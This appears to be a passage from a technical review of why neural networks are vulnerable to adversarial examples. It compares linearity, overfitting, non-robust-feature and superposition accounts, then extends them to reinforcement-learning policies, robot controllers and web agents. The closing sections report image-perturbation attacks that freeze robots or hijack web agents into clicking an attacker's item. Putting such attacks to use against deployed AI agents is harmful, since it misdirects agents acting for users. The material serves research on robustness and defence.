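Tanay and Griffin thought boundaries tilt because of overfitting. A few noisy training images lie on the wrong side of any sensible boundary, and a learning algorithm can still fit them by using small, accidental differences in directions where the data hardly vary. They tested this by replacing 5% of their half-black and half-white images with pure noise, so that no classifier could have an expected error below 2.5% on new images. With regularization, which allows some training errors in exchange for a wider gap between the classes,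 an SVM's boundary tilted by only 3 degrees. Without it, the SVM fitted every training image, but its boundary tilted by 87 degrees and a barely visible perturbation that looked like noise made it misclassify images.

The same happened with the digits. Across seven levels of regularization, the tilt ranged from 4 degrees at the strongest level to 83 degrees at the weakest, and test error was lowest at an intermediate level. Some tilt therefore improves accuracy, but any further tilt only fits noise.

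This result undercuts another of Tanay and Griffin's objections to the linearity account. They had pointed out that the perturbation that fools logistic regression on 3s and 7s is visible and looks roughly like the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, whereas the one that fools GoogLeNet is invisible and looks like noise. If linear models fail so differently, their failure is weak evidence about deep networks. But the unregularized SVM is linear, and it fails much as GoogLeNet does. The contrast seems to be between well and badly regularized models, and Tanay and Griffin went on to suggest that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same tilt.

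### What regularization can and cannot do

A penalty on large weights helps because it changes the direction of the weights as well as their size. Shrinking them alone would not help, since halving every weight leaves the distance to the boundary unchanged. When the weights are large, a correctly classified image usually has a score so high that its loss is close to zero, so the misclassified images dominate training and the boundary tilts to fit them. When the weights are small, every image still contributes to the loss, and training moves the boundary away from all of them. In the limit of small weights, the boundary becomes parallel to that of the nearest-centroid classifier.

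Tanay and Griffin tried stronger weight decay on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with MNIST digits. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. On one example of each digit, the attacks then needed larger perturbations, and these looked more meaningful to a person. This is mildly encouraging, because Goodfellow and colleagues had found no benefit from an ℓ1 penalty on maxout networks, but the comparison used only ten images. Tanay and Griffin also reported that weight decay helped less as models became more nonlinear. For deep networks, *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt.

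The penalty can fail for linear models too. When Tanay and Griffin divided each pixel by its standard deviation before training, the most accurate SVM had a test error of 1.2% and a tilt of more than 85 degrees. When they rescaled the data to have equal variance in every direction, the tilt reached 90 degrees, and a perturbation of length about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to change the classification. Rescaling makes the low-variance directions look as important as the others, so a penalty applied afterwards does not stop the SVM from relying on them. Both classifiers did well on ordinary digits, so choosing the regularization that gives the best accuracy does not guarantee a safe tilt.

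### Controlled experiments on the causes

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tried to separate the suspected causes by varying them one at a time and attacking the resulting networks with FGSM. To vary linearity, they trained small fully connected networks on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay. The networks' ranking by accuracy under attack changed repeatedly as ε grew, and only their confidence differed clearly. Li and colleagues concluded that linearity contributes to the high confidence of the errors, but that they could not attribute the errors themselves to it.

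However, the experiment is a poor test of linearity. Weight decay makes the weights smaller, but a ReLU network with small weights is still piecewise linear, and its linear regions need not be any smaller. Lower scores also mean lower confidence, regardless of where the decision boundary lies.

Another possible cause was the requirement that a classifier's probabilities add up to 1, which forces it to favour some class even when the input is unlike any of them. Li and colleagues removed this requirement by giving each class its own independent probability. Confidence under attack fell, and accuracy held up better than before for ε below about 0.1 but worse above it.

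They then removed both the rule and the final layer's linear weights, and used output units whose response depends on how close the input's features are to stored patterns. These networks kept much higher accuracy under attack than the standard ones. But where such a unit's response is flat, it passes back almost no gradient, so FGSM may fail even though a successful perturbation exists. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite work from 2018 that approximated gradients to break other defences whose gradients were hidden.

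The experiments that vary the data are more convincing. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on three sets of images, each with 11 classes and 1,000 training images per class. In one set, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same photographs, so images within a class often differed more than images from different classes. Another set used 11 ordinary ImageNet categories. In the third, each class consisted of random pixels drawn from its own band of brightness, such as 0 to 23 or 24 to 47. Resistance to FGSM was lowest for the styles and highest for the bands, in line with the ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within them. Resistance on the bands fell when they were made to overlap. Input dimension and architecture were the same throughout, so neither can explain the differences.

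Training on fewer MNIST digit classes also made networks more resistant to attack, even when the total number of training images stayed at 10,000. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues removed the training images that ten shallow networks had all consistently misclassified. A deeper network trained on the remaining images resisted attack better than one trained on the full set or one trained after removing the same number of images at random, though it was slightly less accurate on ordinary images. They had a different explanation, but the result is also what one would expect if fitting awkward examples tilts the boundary.

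### Which weights, data and norm the account needs

For some data, no choice of weights gives a linear classifier much resistance. Averaging the max-norm distance over two classes of equal size, again counting errors as negative, gives

½ w·(j − i) / ‖w‖₁.

This is at most half the largest difference between the two class averages in any single input. For the half-black and half-white images, that difference is 1, so the maximum is 0.5, which weights of 0 and 1 achieve.

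Now suppose that 784 inputs each average 0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, with independent bell-curve noise of standard deviation 0.5. One input alone gives the right answer only 54% of the time. Adding up all 784 gives an average score of 39.2 with a standard deviation of √784 × 0.5 = 14, which is right 99.7% of the time. The ceiling on the average distance is 0.05, a tenth of the noise already present in each input. High dimension matters here because it lets a classifier be accurate by combining many weak clues, each of which an attacker can cancel with a tiny change. (Clues of this sort reappear in the literature as non-robust features.)

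A linear model's vulnerability also depends on the norm that limits the attacker. Under an ℓ1 limit of ε, the attacker does best by changing only the input with the largest weight, which shifts the score by ε times that weight, however many other inputs there are. Under a max-norm limit of ε, the attacker can change every input by up to ε, and Goodfellow and colleagues' sum over n terms depends on this.

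So a linear model is vulnerable to small max-norm attacks if it puts much of its weight on inputs or directions that add little to the score, or if the classes differ only slightly in every input. Better training can correct the weights in the first case. In the second, every linear classifier is vulnerable, and only changing the inputs or using a nonlinear model could help.

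## The view that the cause lies in the features networks learn

A classifier that adds up hundreds of weak clues can be very accurate and very easy to attack, even if nothing went wrong in its training. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that much the same is true of image classifiers. In their view, ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the correct label on new images but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Networks are trained only for accuracy, so they learn these patterns along with the ones people use.

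### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance 1 over the data. Let the label y be 1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation δ for every input:

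E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

One such feature is the sum of the 784 weak inputs from the earlier example, which averages 39.2 or −39.2 with a standard deviation of 14. Dividing the sum by 41.6 gives it a variance of 1 and a usefulness of 39.2/41.6 = 0.94, out of a possible 1. An attacker who can change every input by 0.1 can move the sum by 78.4, which lowers the usefulness to −0.94 and makes the feature an equally strong sign of the wrong class. By contrast, a pixel that is always white in one class and black in the other has a usefulness of 1, and the same attack only lowers it to 0.8.

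Ordinary training treats these two features alike because its loss depends only on how well they predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial vulnerability a human phenomenon. People decide which changes count as small, and the training data contains no information about that decision.

### Changing the images but not the training

If fragile patterns in the data cause the vulnerability, an ordinary network trained on data without them should be more robust. To remove these patterns, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they altered a second, randomly chosen image until the robust network's last feature layer responded to it as it did to the first. They gave the altered image the first image's label. The altered image therefore contained the patterns that the robust network relied on, and anything else in it was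 unrelated to the label.

They then trained new networks in the ordinary way and attacked them under an ℓ2 limit of ε:

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on images matched to the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images matched to a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
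| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Networks with the same architecture and kind of training had almost no resistance or a fair amount, depending on the training images. So architecture alone does not determine how vulnerable a network is, even if it keeps the network close to linear. But the more resistant network may have larger scores relative to its gradients, so the result does not show whether small changes add up linearly in the networks that fail.

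### Learning from wrong labels

In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the perturbations matched the labels. They trained a standard network and picked a target class for each training image. They then perturbed the image until the network assigned it to that class, and relabeled it to match. Finally, they trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary images with the correct labels.

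The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range. The ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10 was 0.5. That is about 0.009 per colour value if the change is spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, or a little over two steps on the 8-bit scale of 0 to 255. To a person, the images looked unchanged but wrongly labelled.

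| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish. Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10%.)

Fixed targets make the test harder. Each class is always relabeled as the next one on the list, so that, for example, every cat is labeled "deer". A network that learned to label cat shapes "deer" would then get ordinary cats wrong. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave the correct label to 43.7% of ordinary test images and the shifted label to 16.2%, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible objects. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the perturbations, the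 new network gave the correct label to 5.8% and the shifted label to 65.5%. Small perturbations hardly change a robust network's output, so these perturbations added few patterns for the new network to learn.

The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the target class. If they worked only because of quirks of the original network, such as a boundary tilted to fit noisy examples, the new network would have learned those quirks and failed on new images. Ilyas and colleagues used this argument against Tanay and Griffin's view that the cause is overfitting.

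The same result occurs in a linear problem, so it is not an argument against linearity. With the 784 weak inputs described earlier and ε = 0.1, the attack shifts an example whose inputs average 0.05 until they average −0.05, and the example then gets the other class's label. The relabelled data have the same distribution as the original, so a classifier trained on them learns the correct rule.

### Objections to the experiment

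The journal *Distill* published several comments on this work in August 2019, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses*. One objection was that the perturbations might carry faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. With random targets, images labelled "cat" are half cats and half dogs, so the feature averages 0 before the attack and 0.1 after it. A new network can learn the right rule from that trace. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) attributed at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy on the random-target data to robust features.

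Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had introduced fixed targets for this reason. A cat with the label "dog" still has a value of 0.9 on that feature, so the feature can only mislead the new network. This is a good answer, but it means relying on the fixed-target figures of 43.7% and 64.4% rather than the more striking ones for random targets.

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) found a gap in the definition. The sum of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one counts as useful and non-robust, even though its fragile part predicts nothing. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that an attack on such a sum would reverse only the useless part. With fixed targets, the new network would then learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class and fail on ordinary images, but it did not fail on them.

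Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was merely copying the old one, and showed that networks can also learn from images that another model has mislabelled without any attack. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the effect also occurs when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network cannot be copying weights. They argued that if it copies features instead, this is what their hypothesis claims, because copied features would help on new images only if they were useful there.

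Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, did the most to narrow the claim. He constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and teach a new network nothing useful. He also built a dataset on which standard networks stay robust as long as there is no label noise or overfitting. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to trace all vulnerability to useful features, only to show that fixing bugs would not remove it. The original experiment therefore shows that non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability, but not how much of it they cause.

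Researchers are still working out the distinction between features and bugs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns count as useful features, because Ilyas and colleagues had extracted them with supervised models. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights.

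### A Gaussian model with a linear classifier

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple problem in which the most accurate classifier is a fragile one. The inputs follow a bell curve, or Gaussian, centred on μ for one class and on −μ for the other, with the same covariance Σ (a table of how much the inputs vary, separately and together). The learner estimates μ and Σ and chooses the more probable class, which is given by the sign of

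x·Σ⁻¹μ.

This is a linear score with weights w = Σ⁻¹μ. If the inputs vary independently, each weight is the input's mean divided by its variance, so an input that hardly varies can get a very large weight.

Suppose μ = (1, 0.1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.05. The weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84% for the larger input alone. But the centre of the class has a score of 1 + 4 = 5, and the weights have an ℓ2 norm of about 40, so the boundary is only 0.125 from the centre. It is tilted 83 degrees from the nearest-centroid boundary. No other boundary is more accurate, so the tilt here is not due to overfitting, which Tanay and Griffin blamed for such angles.

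Ilyas and colleagues trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. Straight-line distance limits the attacker, while the classifier in effect measures distance in standard deviations of the data. They considered an attacker who faces a penalty, at a rate C, for making larger changes. The attack then raises the learner's loss by

(1 + 1/(Cσ₁ − 1))² + … + (1 + 1/(Cσ_d − 1))² − d,

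where σ₁ to σ_d are the variances in the d directions. For a given total variance, this is smallest when all the variances are equal. With C = 3, variances of 1 and 1 give an increase of 2.5, while variances of 1.5 and 0.5 give 8.7.

For a slightly relaxed version of the problem, they proved that adversarial training leaves the estimated mean alone but replaces each variance σ with

σ/2 + 1/λ + √(σ/λ + σ²/4),

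where λ gets smaller as the permitted attack gets larger. In the two-input example, λ = 10 changes the variances from 1 and 0.0025 to 1.19 and 0.117, and the weights from (1, 40) to about (0.84, 0.85). The distance to the boundary rises from 0.125 to 0.77 and the tilt falls to 40 degrees, but accuracy drops to 86%. The trade-off is not universal. Ilyas and colleagues describe other data on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training would not find it.

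### More features than dimensions

Gorton and Lewis favour the superposition account, which is based on how a network stores its features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a decoder can still recover each of them. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores 100 features, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. This effect, called interference, does little harm if only a few features are active at once.

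Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. An ordinary image activates two of them at strength 1, which adds 0.2 to the target, and a ReLU with a constant of −0.2 cancels it. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the constant cancels only 0.2 of that. Gorton and Lewis note that an attacker can repeat this at every layer. The arithmetic is the same as for the linear score, with overlaps in place of weights.

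In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features and reconstruct it. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. Gorton and Lewis repeated this with 100 features and 20 units, then tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. The average overlap between features was about twice as large in ordinary models as in robust ones. However, vulnerability dipped when features settled into opposite pairs, and robust models often resisted attack better than expected from their level of superposition. The arrangement of the features evidently matters as well as their number.

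Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran a test that bears directly on linearity. Their network had two linear layers with few units between them. Each input was a list of numbers divided into blocks, one per class, and the correct class was the one whose block had the largest total, so they could check whether an attack had changed the true answer.

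When the networks had fewer units than classes, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps. The cosine similarity between the actual and predicted directions was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 units and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 units, where 1 means identical directions and random directions give about 0. When the networks had as many units as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size tested. Both kinds of network were entirely linear, so linearity cannot explain the difference.

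The evidence is weaker for real image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between the output weights predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 units, but only 0.16 when it had 10. Without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 under light weight decay and 0.79 under very strong weight decay, which compresses the network's features into fewer dimensions. The correlations are therefore low in the networks with the least compression, and they describe the form of an attack, not how easily it succeeds. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is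 necessary.

Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, so they looked for signs of it with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately than that of ordinary ones, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks exploit interference, but FGSM attacks raised it only to 128. These measurements of superposition are indirect, and Shi and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points can score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

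Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect superposition with non-robust features. He gave a toy model 30 strong features to represent robust ones and 70 weak features to represent non-robust ones. The strong features were 30 times larger. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels. This result was close to inevitable, because the attack, at a tenth of the average length of the whole input, was several times larger than any weak feature.

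No one has yet shown that less interference makes a large network less vulnerable to adversarial attack. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reports fine-tuning language models to use nearly perpendicular features without losing task performance, but leaves open the effect on adversarial vulnerability.

### Where these views conflict with the linearity account

Much of the disagreement arises because the two accounts address different questions. Ilyas and colleagues ask which patterns a model relies on, while Goodfellow and colleagues explain how small changes to many inputs add up. Both answers are true in the Gaussian model, where the data determine the weights and the linear sum determines how much damage a perturbation does. Stevinson and colleagues also describe their account as a refinement of the linear one. Linearity makes gradient attacks possible, and the overlaps between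 features determine which directions are sensitive.

Researchers disagree over whether linearity is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues' linear network with enough units is a counterexample to the claim that it is, as is Tanay and Griffin's classifier for half-black images. Ilyas and colleagues add that some adversarial examples violate local linearity, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Both objections depend on measurements of trained networks.

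The accounts also suggest different remedies. If linearity is the cause, the remedy is a more nonlinear model. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a more nonlinear network would still learn fragile patterns that improve its accuracy, so the training objective or the data would have to change. If superposition is the main cause, the network needs more dimensions or fewer features.

The feature-based views also conflict with each other. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a pattern's fragility to the data and the limit on the attacker, while Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same pattern can be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it. Neither cause is necessary for fragility. The two-input Gaussian classifier is fragile although its features do not share a dimension, and the attacks on the compressed linear network change inputs that are irrelevant to the choice between the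 two classes.

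## The case that the explanation carries over to deep reinforcement learning

The algebra of the linear score is the same whether the score separates two digits or ranks two moves in a game. If near-linearity explains why image classifiers fail, it may explain why policies fail too. The argument for this has four premises:

1. No step of the derivation uses labels or images. It needs only a score that depends on the input, and a limit on how far each input value may move.
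2. Policies consist of the same network components as classifiers.
3. Policies often have inputs with very many dimensions.
4. A small change in the scores can change the action the policy chooses.

Behzadan and Munir (2017) made an early version of this argument in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*. A DQN learns by gradient descent on a loss, much as a classifier does, so they expected its Q-value network to have adversarial examples too. Their experiments on Pong confirmed this.

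The objections to the linearity account also apply to deep reinforcement learning. Tanay and Griffin's half-black images show that a linear classifier can resist attack, and a linear policy could presumably do the same. The rival accounts apply too, since an agent that learns from reward could pick up fragile patterns that help it score. A successful attack on a policy is therefore evidence for linearity only if it fits the arithmetic of the linearity account better than it fits the other explanations.

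### An attack without a correct answer

A classifier's loss compares its output with the correct label. Huang and colleagues replace that label with the policy's most probable action. If that action has probability p₁, the loss is −log p₁, and raising the loss makes the policy less likely to choose the action. The same substitution lets FGSM attack a classifier when the attacker does not know an image's true label.

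FGSM needed an extra step for DQN, because a trained DQN gives probability 1 to the action with the highest Q-value and 0 to the others. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters these probabilities, so their gradient is zero nearly everywhere and FGSM can't use it. Huang and colleagues therefore computed the attack from a softmax of the Q-values, which gives each action a probability proportional to e^Q. The agent still took the action with the highest Q-value.

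For example, Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.0 become probabilities of 44%, 40% and 16%. The gradient of the loss is then

∇ₓJ = 0.40(∇Q₂ − ∇Q₁) + 0.16(∇Q₃ − ∇Q₁),

so the attack lowers the best action's Q-value relative to the others, and mostly relative to the runner-up. With only two actions, the FGSM step would be ε sign(∇Q₂ − ∇Q₁). That is the worst perturbation of a linear score whose weights are the difference between the two slopes, so the derivation applies to policies unchanged.

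But the linearity explanation predicts only that the agent's action will change, not that its return will fall. The second-ranked action may be almost as good as the best one, and FGSM does not target the action that would hurt the agent most.

FGSM is still in use. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library for testing the robustness of policies, includes a version that uses the policy's loss. The library limits the perturbation by the max norm when the actions are discrete and by the ℓ2 norm when they are continuous.

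### Shared components and the size of the pieces

Huang and colleagues used the same ReLU network with every training algorithm, so each policy's scores are piecewise linear in the pixels. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) write that such an Atari policy "behaves similarly to a classifier in test time". They add that other researchers had already made DQN agents more robust with defences designed for classifiers.

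The linearity account requires both shared components and linear pieces that are large compared with the attack. Huang and colleagues attribute FGSM's success to deep models often learning piecewise-linear functions "with surprisingly large pieces". They assume this without measuring it, and the remark is about image classifiers, not their own policies.

Other researchers have made conflicting assumptions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of policy networks to their "highly non-linear" nature, but *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes policies as having an "approximately linear structure" because policies trained on different games are sensitive in similar directions.

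Kos and Song, in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, mapped the actions of a Pong policy around a single frame, with the FGSM direction on one axis and a random perpendicular direction on the other. The map was fragmented, with small changes to the frame switching the action back and forth. It stayed fragmented after they merged actions that have the same effect in Pong.

Some of the fragments that seem to count against large linear pieces could come from how Kos and Song made the map. The policy chooses its actions at random according to their probabilities, so they sampled seven actions at each point and plotted the most common one. If two actions have probabilities of 55% and 45%, the less likely one will be the most common in 39% of such sets of seven. Even a policy with perfectly linear scores would therefore give a speckled map wherever two actions were nearly tied.

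### 28,224 inputs and a narrow lead

Suppose two actions compete in the Atari network, and the slopes of their Q-values differ by 0.005 or −0.005 on each of its 28,224 inputs. An aligned perturbation of ε = 0.001 shifts the gap between the Q-values by

28,224 × 0.005 × 0.001 = 0.141.

Changing each input by 0.001 with a random sign typically shifts the gap by √28,224 × 0.005 × 0.001 = 0.00084, which is 168 times less than the attack does. To match the attack, the random changes would have to be 0.168 per input, or about a sixth of the brightness range.

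The score that the attacker has to overcome here is the lead of the best action over the runner-up, so the max-norm distance to the point where the action changes is

(Q₁ − Q₂) / ‖∇Q₁ − ∇Q₂‖₁.

This lead can be very small, because an agent can often correct a wrong move on the next step. Suppose the right move wins a point in 50 steps, the wrong move wins it in 51, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%. The Q-values are then 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605 and 0.99⁵¹ = 0.599. With the slopes in the example, a change of about 0.00004 per input makes the agent choose the wrong move.

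A small change in a policy's scores can easily change its action, but the actions that are easiest to change may also matter least. In this example, the agent loses only 0.006 from one wrong move. An attack that changes many actions may therefore do little harm, unless it also works when the top action has a large lead or the small losses add up over many steps.

There is little direct evidence that policies with more inputs are easier to attack. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) tested the idea in simulated sumo wrestling, where the attacker controls the victim's opponent and the victim observes the opponent's joint positions. The attacker won much less often with ant-like bodies, where those positions made up 15 of the victim's inputs, than with humanoid bodies, where they made up 24. However, the contests differed in body type as well as in the number of inputs. The opponent's movements also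 changed the contest itself, which an observation attack does not do.

### Four games and three training algorithms

Huang and colleagues attacked policies for four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game, they trained five policies with each of A3C, TRPO and DQN, starting from different random weights. From each set of five, they kept up to three policies that scored within 80% of the best, though in some cases, such as Seaquest with A3C, only one qualified. They report average undiscounted returns over ten playthroughs.

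They computed the best perturbation of a linearized loss under three norms, and set the limits so that a perturbation of ε on every input would exactly reach each one:

| Limit | Best perturbation | Size of the limit at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Max norm | Move every input by ε, following the sign of the gradient | 0.001 per input |
| ℓ2 | Move along the gradient, for a total length of ε√n | 0.168 in total length |
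| ℓ1 | Change the inputs with the largest gradients as far as possible, until the changes add up to εn | 28.2 in total, enough to turn 28 black pixels white |

Huang and colleagues found that small perturbations considerably reduced the return in every game and algorithm they tested. In many cases, a max-norm attack with ε = 0.001 reduced it by half or more. This ε is about a quarter of one step on an 8-bit brightness scale and a seventh of the ε that Goodfellow and colleagues used to make a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Since rounding to 8 bits removes such a perturbation, the attacker would have to add it after the frame has been converted to more precise numbers. This limits the practical threat, but the result still shows that the network is sensitive to very small changes in its input.

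At the same ε, the ℓ1 attack did the most damage, as expected if the loss is linear. For example, if the loss has a gradient of (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.1) over four inputs and ε = 0.1, the max-norm attack raises the loss by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The ℓ2 attack has length 0.2 and raises it by 0.2 × 0.47 = 0.094. The ℓ1 attack changes only the first input, by 0.4, and raises the loss by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. For a linear loss, the ℓ1 attack is always at least as strong as the other two, as long as no input reaches the end of its range.

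But the ℓ1 result only weakly supports the linearity account, because this attack makes a few large changes instead of many tiny ones. Some of these changes, such as the fake ball in Pong, might confuse a person as well.

DQN policies were the most vulnerable, especially to max-norm attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Huang and colleagues don't explain why, and neither the network's components nor the input dimension can account for it, because all the policies had the same network architecture and the same number of inputs.

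DQN may be easier to attack because it has to learn the actual values of its actions, however close they are, and then always takes the action with the highest value. TRPO and A3C train action probabilities directly, so they can push the scores of good and bad actions far apart. If this is the reason, the linear explanation would still apply, but the size of attack needed would depend on the training algorithm. With at most three policies per combination, though, the differences between algorithms are less certain than the vulnerability they all share.

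Since these 2017 experiments, researchers have trained agents specifically to resist such attacks. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports on DQN agents trained to withstand perturbations of 1/255 and tested at up to 5/255, almost 20 times Huang and colleagues' 0.001. Its method, CAR-DQN, outperformed earlier robust agents in Pong and BankHeist at the larger perturbation sizes. Networks that play Atari games therefore need not be as sensitive as the early agents were.

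### Aligned perturbations against random noise

If many small changes do damage because their effects add up in the same direction, random changes of the same size should do very little. Huang and colleagues did not test random noise, but Kos and Song did, on an A3C policy for Pong. The policy's input was a single 42 × 42 frame, so n = 1,764 and the largest possible advantage of aligned changes over random signs is a factor of √1,764 = 42.

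Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the policy, while noise of up to 0.05 severely reduced its performance. FGSM attacks succeeded with changes of 0.001 per pixel. Noise could therefore be at least twenty times as large as a successful attack and still do little harm, which is roughly in line with the arithmetic of the linear explanation.

The comparison is only approximate because the two kinds of perturbation differ in more than direction. Kos and Song drew the noise for each pixel uniformly between 0 and a maximum β, so the noise made the whole frame slightly brighter and never darkened a pixel. Ignoring this brightening and assuming weights of equal size, β would have to be about 0.15 for the noise to shift a linear score as much as FGSM does at 0.001, but the policy broke down at a β of 0.05. The brightening or unequal weights could explain this difference, or FGSM at 0.001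 may have been stronger than it needed to be.

*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (2020) used a better-matched baseline, in which each input moved up or down at random. The policy was a DQN that managed the energy use of a delivery vehicle with a battery and a fuel engine. FGSM did more harm than random signs or evenly distributed noise. On one short trip that needed no fuel, the vehicle burned 2.65 litres under attack. The perturbations changed the Q-values so much that their ranking looked random.

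These results show that a perturbation's direction matters much more than its size, as the linearity account predicts. But the accounts based on tilted boundaries and fragile features predict this too, since they also imply that a policy is sensitive in particular directions that random noise seldom follows. A more specific test would be whether the advantage of adversarial perturbations over noise grows like √n as the frame gets larger, but neither experiment varied the input size.

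### Robots and web agents that work from images

The same kind of attack works on much newer policies. A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the carrot". In *ADVLA*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenVLA, an open model of this kind, on simulated robot-arm tasks. They limited the attack and random noise to the same max-norm, so the comparison is cleaner than the one on Pong. Without any perturbation, the robot failed 23.5% of the time.

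| Limit per pixel | Failures with random noise | Failures under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 24.3% | 39.2% |
| 4/255 | 25.2% | 90.7% |
| 8/255 | 23.9% | 100% |

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, tried to make robots stop moving and ignore their instructions. With a limit of 4/255, their attack succeeded on 73.3% of images for the model SpatialVLA, 95.4% for OpenVLA and 59.8% for π₀. Random noise succeeded on 0%, 8.3% and 0%. On SpatialVLA, the attack almost never worked at 1/255, even though that limit is nearly four times the ε that often halved Atari agents' returns in 2017. The two kinds of failure are not directly comparable, because freezing a robot requires one particular output, while a game-playing agent can lose points in many ways.

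Random noise can make these models fail. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) reports average failure rates of 48% under Gaussian noise and 85% under salt-and-pepper noise. But salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels completely black or white, so it is far larger under the max norm than any of the attacks above.

Web agents that choose what to click from a screenshot are also vulnerable. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, altered a single picture on a web page, such as a product photo, by up to 16/255. They used only tasks in which the agent would otherwise have clicked on something else. Across four agent set-ups, the agent clicked on the attacker's item 85.4% to 96.2% of the time. On shopping sites, the attack succeeded 93.8% of the time at 16/255 and 73.2% at 8/255.

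The attack was weakest on home-service listings, where it succeeded 69% to 80% of the time. These listings often have smaller pictures, which give the attacker fewer pixels to change, so the result fits the premise about dimension. But users of these sites also tend to ask for qualities such as experience, which an agent cannot judge from a photo.

Noise did more damage here than in the robot experiments. When Han and colleagues added random noise of up to 16/255 to every product picture, without any attack, the agents completed only 58.5% of the tasks they had completed before. The noise covered many pictures and the attack only one, so the two conditions are not matched. Still, these agents evidently tolerate noise less well than one would expect from the arithmetic for a linear score with a comfortable lead.

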